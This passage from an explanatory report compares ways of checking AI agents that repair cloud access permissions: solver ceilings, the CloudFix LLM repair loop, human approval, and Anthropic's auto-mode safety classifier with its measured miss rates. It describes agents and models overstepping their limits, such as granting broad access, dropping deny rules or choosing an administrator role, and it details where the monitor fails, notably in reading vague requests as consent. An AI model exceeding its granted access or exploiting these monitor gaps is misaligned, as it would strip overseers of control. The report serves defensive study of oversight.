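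Like a permissions boundary, the ceiling doesn't prevent an unnecessary grant if the real problem was a mistyped bucket name. Comparing role policies also misses any access that the agent opens through the bucket's own rules. The solver treats the right to change those rules like any other right, so whoever writes the ceiling has to know that this right can be used to gain the others.

Comparing the new policy with the old one is more useful when the repair is supposed to remove access. The checker can search for requests that only the new policy allows, then for requests that only the old policy allows. If it finds neither, the two policies allow exactly the same requests and the repair has removed no access. This comparison could have exposed the repair in *TerraProbe* that split a wildcard rule without reducing access.

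### Checking a list of requests

A team that hasn't agreed on a limit for permissions may still be able to list some requests that should succeed and some that should fail. CloudFix, which Hall and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses such a list to repair a policy.

CloudFix first uses a solver to find the requests the policy gets wrong, then looks for the rule responsible. If the policy allows a request it should refuse, CloudFix tests each allow rule by itself to see which ones let the request through. If the policy refuses a request it should allow, CloudFix adds each deny rule in turn to a policy that otherwise allows everything. Any deny rule that still blocks the request is at fault. If none does, an allow rule is missing, as in the invoice example.

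A language model then receives the policy, the list and this report, and writes a new policy. The solver checks the result against the list, and the cycle repeats up to five times. Hall and colleagues tested this on the 282 faulty policies from the AWS forum, using CodeLlama-7B, a small and now old model. A complete repair had to get every request on the list right:

| Requests on the list | Complete repairs without the fault report | Complete repairs with it |
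|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

Telling the model which rule was at fault clearly helped with the shorter lists, but at 50 requests the difference in average accuracy was not statistically significant. Three other small models did much worse than CodeLlama with 30 requests, completing 6.7% to 13.8% of the repairs, so the results depend heavily on the model. A current model might handle the longer lists easily, but the paper didn't test any.

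Several of the model's mistakes can widen access. It left out deny rules, dropped conditions that limited access to certain IP addresses, and replaced the intended user with an account's root identity. But the seven complete repairs with 50 requests listed specific permissions instead of using broad wildcards. The request lists probably encouraged this, since the policy should refuse about 40% of their requests.

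CloudFix's verification is narrower than a comparison with a ceiling, because the solver checks only the listed requests. If the invoice team lists one read that should work and one deletion that should fail, 255 over-grants still pass. A longer list would exclude more of them, but the model had the most trouble with longer lists.

Hall and colleagues tested the repaired policies on requests the model hadn't seen. These were variants of a request the original policy had got wrong, such as reading other files in the same folder. With the fault report, the policies handled 84.9% of them correctly, compared with 79.9% without it. This test is useful for checking whether a rule is general enough, but weak for checking whether it's too general.

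A program generated most of the lists from each policy's own contents and then reversed some of the expected answers to create faults, so those lists didn't represent what any owner wanted. In a small test on ten policies, GPT-5 wrote the requests from the user's description of the problem, and accuracy rose from 46.7% to 86.4%. But GPT-5 also saw the corrected policy that an AWS engineer had supplied, which a team wouldn't have during an outage.

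If five rounds don't produce a complete repair, CloudFix returns the policy that got the most requests right. That policy could be a sensible draft for an administrator, but applying it automatically would be dangerous because the score counts a wrongly refused read and a wrongly allowed deletion as equal mistakes. A policy that scores 90% on ten requests may still allow a deletion it should refuse.

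The solver took at most 1.3% of the average repair time, and the language model took the rest. So adding a ceiling comparison to the loop would probably add little time, at least for policies of this size.

### What people approve

Many teams rely on human approval instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how well this works. The company published it on 7 August to explain why Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

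A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

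Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A system that required both the classifier and the testers to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is hardly more than the classifier alone, because the testers approved the large majority of commands. They refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the same commands were probably hard for both to judge.

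Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue may well explain the drop, but unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

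There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general rate for human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, without their own code or data at risk, which could have made them careless. Knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. The published comparison also doesn't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

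Willison (2026) accepts in a blog post that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment can't show how the testers or the classifier would have handled a rule that looks harmless, such as one that gives the invoice service access to one more bucket.

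### Prompts, plans and permanent exceptions

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which fits the experiment. Most prompts concern routine commands, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Part of this difference probably has nothing to do with safety, since users can reject a plan because they want the work done another way. But the difference also suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it describes an outcome they care about. "The invoice service will be able to read orders from every region" may get more attention than the command that grants this access.

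Users who tire of the prompts can add an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are practically equivalent because they allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore wrote a very broad one if these percentages are of all users, or about half did if they are of rule writers only.

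The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Like the administrators who grant too much access, these users probably chose the quickest way to stop the interruptions. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest of these rules, so the classifier still checks the commands they would have allowed.

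Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People who work on riskier systems may prefer manual approval, which would produce a gap even if both checks worked equally well. Another limitation is that a model, rather than a person, graded the harm.

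The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which could be consistent with its experiment. An engineer who examines one important change may do far better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session, but the experiment didn't measure that kind of review.

### Why one classifier misses 11% or 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode from April 2026, reported a very different figure. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action, how many targets they could refer to, and whether mistakes would affect a shared or production system. One of the vaguer requests includes the phrase "my stale job for ticket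 4812 could use attention".

For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the user had authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything else. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

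Another AI model, Claude Opus, made these judgements. A person independently checked 50 of them and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed ones would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, so the measurement is fairly reliable for this set of tasks.

It would still be wrong to conclude that the classifier misses four in five dangerous actions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports much lower miss rates on other tests, and they differ in what they count as dangerous:

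| Test set | What made an action dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | The employee refused it, or somebody flagged it later | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | It would send sensitive data to the wrong place | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands in the tester study | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| 142 unsafe actions in AmPermBench | It affected a target the user hadn't authorised | 81.0% |

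The 52 real actions are the closest to everyday mistakes, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed. AmPermBench doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so difficult cases are much more common than on a normal working day. Ji, Li and colleagues say their rate isn't directly comparable with the 17%, and attribute the difference to workload rather than a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

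The two teams also define authorisation differently. AmPermBench treats a vague remark about a stale job as permission to cancel that job, so it counts blocking the cancellation as a mistake. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Some of the 22 safe actions that auto mode blocked may have been correct refusals by Anthropic's standard.

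A more cautious classifier also blocks more safe actions. In AmPermBench, the miss rate was 74.7% when a request concerned a production or shared system, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, but the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. A team would notice those blocks immediately and might switch the classifier off.

AmPermBench tested one model on invented tasks, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo's examples were attacks rather than ambiguous requests, so it's unclear how much the classifier's rate on AmPermBench would improve.

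Despite their different rates, the two teams point to a similar weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked for a pull request to be cleaned up, the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. AmPermBench consists almost entirely of similar questions about how far a request extends.

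When an agent repairs a permission, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This protects the classifier from persuasive text in a log, but it also hides the log line naming the bucket that the system refused access to. If the user has only written "fix the nightly job", the classifier can probably recognise the all-buckets rule as excessive, but it has little basis for deciding whether `orders-all` is the right bucket.

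### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about both habits. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance.

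The survey asked about seven types of action, and counting everyone who often approved at least one of them without close review gives a high total. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Changing permissions wasn't a separate category, and the closest was changing deployment, infrastructure or production settings.

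Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, less often approved such settings changes without close review, and they were more careful with privileged commands and sensitive data. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs help by giving developers something concrete to check, although careful people may simply be more likely to read diffs. Shen's experiment with *Multiview* supports Wu's explanation, since administrators made far fewer insecure fixes when a report showed them what access each option would allow.

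Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept logs of agent actions or audited them, so many careless approvals would be hard to find later.

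The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own habits, and "often" can mean different things to different people. The sample also isn't representative, because the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and dropped 251 for finishing too quickly. That was probably wise in a survey that paid participants, but it makes the results depend partly on where they set the time limit. The survey supports Anthropic's general finding that approval is often superficial, and its researchers weren't selling the alternative. It can't confirm the 13.6%, because it didn't test whether anyone would catch a dangerous request.

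### What each check needs

The solver needs a stated ceiling on rights. The invoice service has a narrow job, so its ceiling takes a few lines. If a dozen services share a role, the ceiling has to cover all their rights, so a repair within that ceiling can give one service access that only another needs. As with permissions, nobody is likely to complain about a ceiling that is too high, so someone other than the repair agent has to maintain it and periodically check whether it could be lower.

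Human approval requires an attentive reviewer, and attention seems to run out quickly. A ceiling could reduce the number of questions. The executor could apply repairs within it and ask a person only about the others, using the solver's example to describe the consequence: "After this change, the invoice service could delete payroll files. Allow it?" None of these studies tested that combination, but it would avoid the long run of routine prompts, after which the testers did worst.

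A classifier needs a clear record of what the user authorised. When Claude chose an administrator role to set up billing access, the classifier could compare that role with the request, which had specified read-only access. A repair triggered by an alert may have no request behind it, only a standing instruction to keep the nightly jobs running. The team could make that instruction more precise, for example by allowing the agent to give the invoice service read access to the two order buckets and nothing more. That limit would be a ceiling, and a solver could check the repair against it without interpreting anyone's intent.
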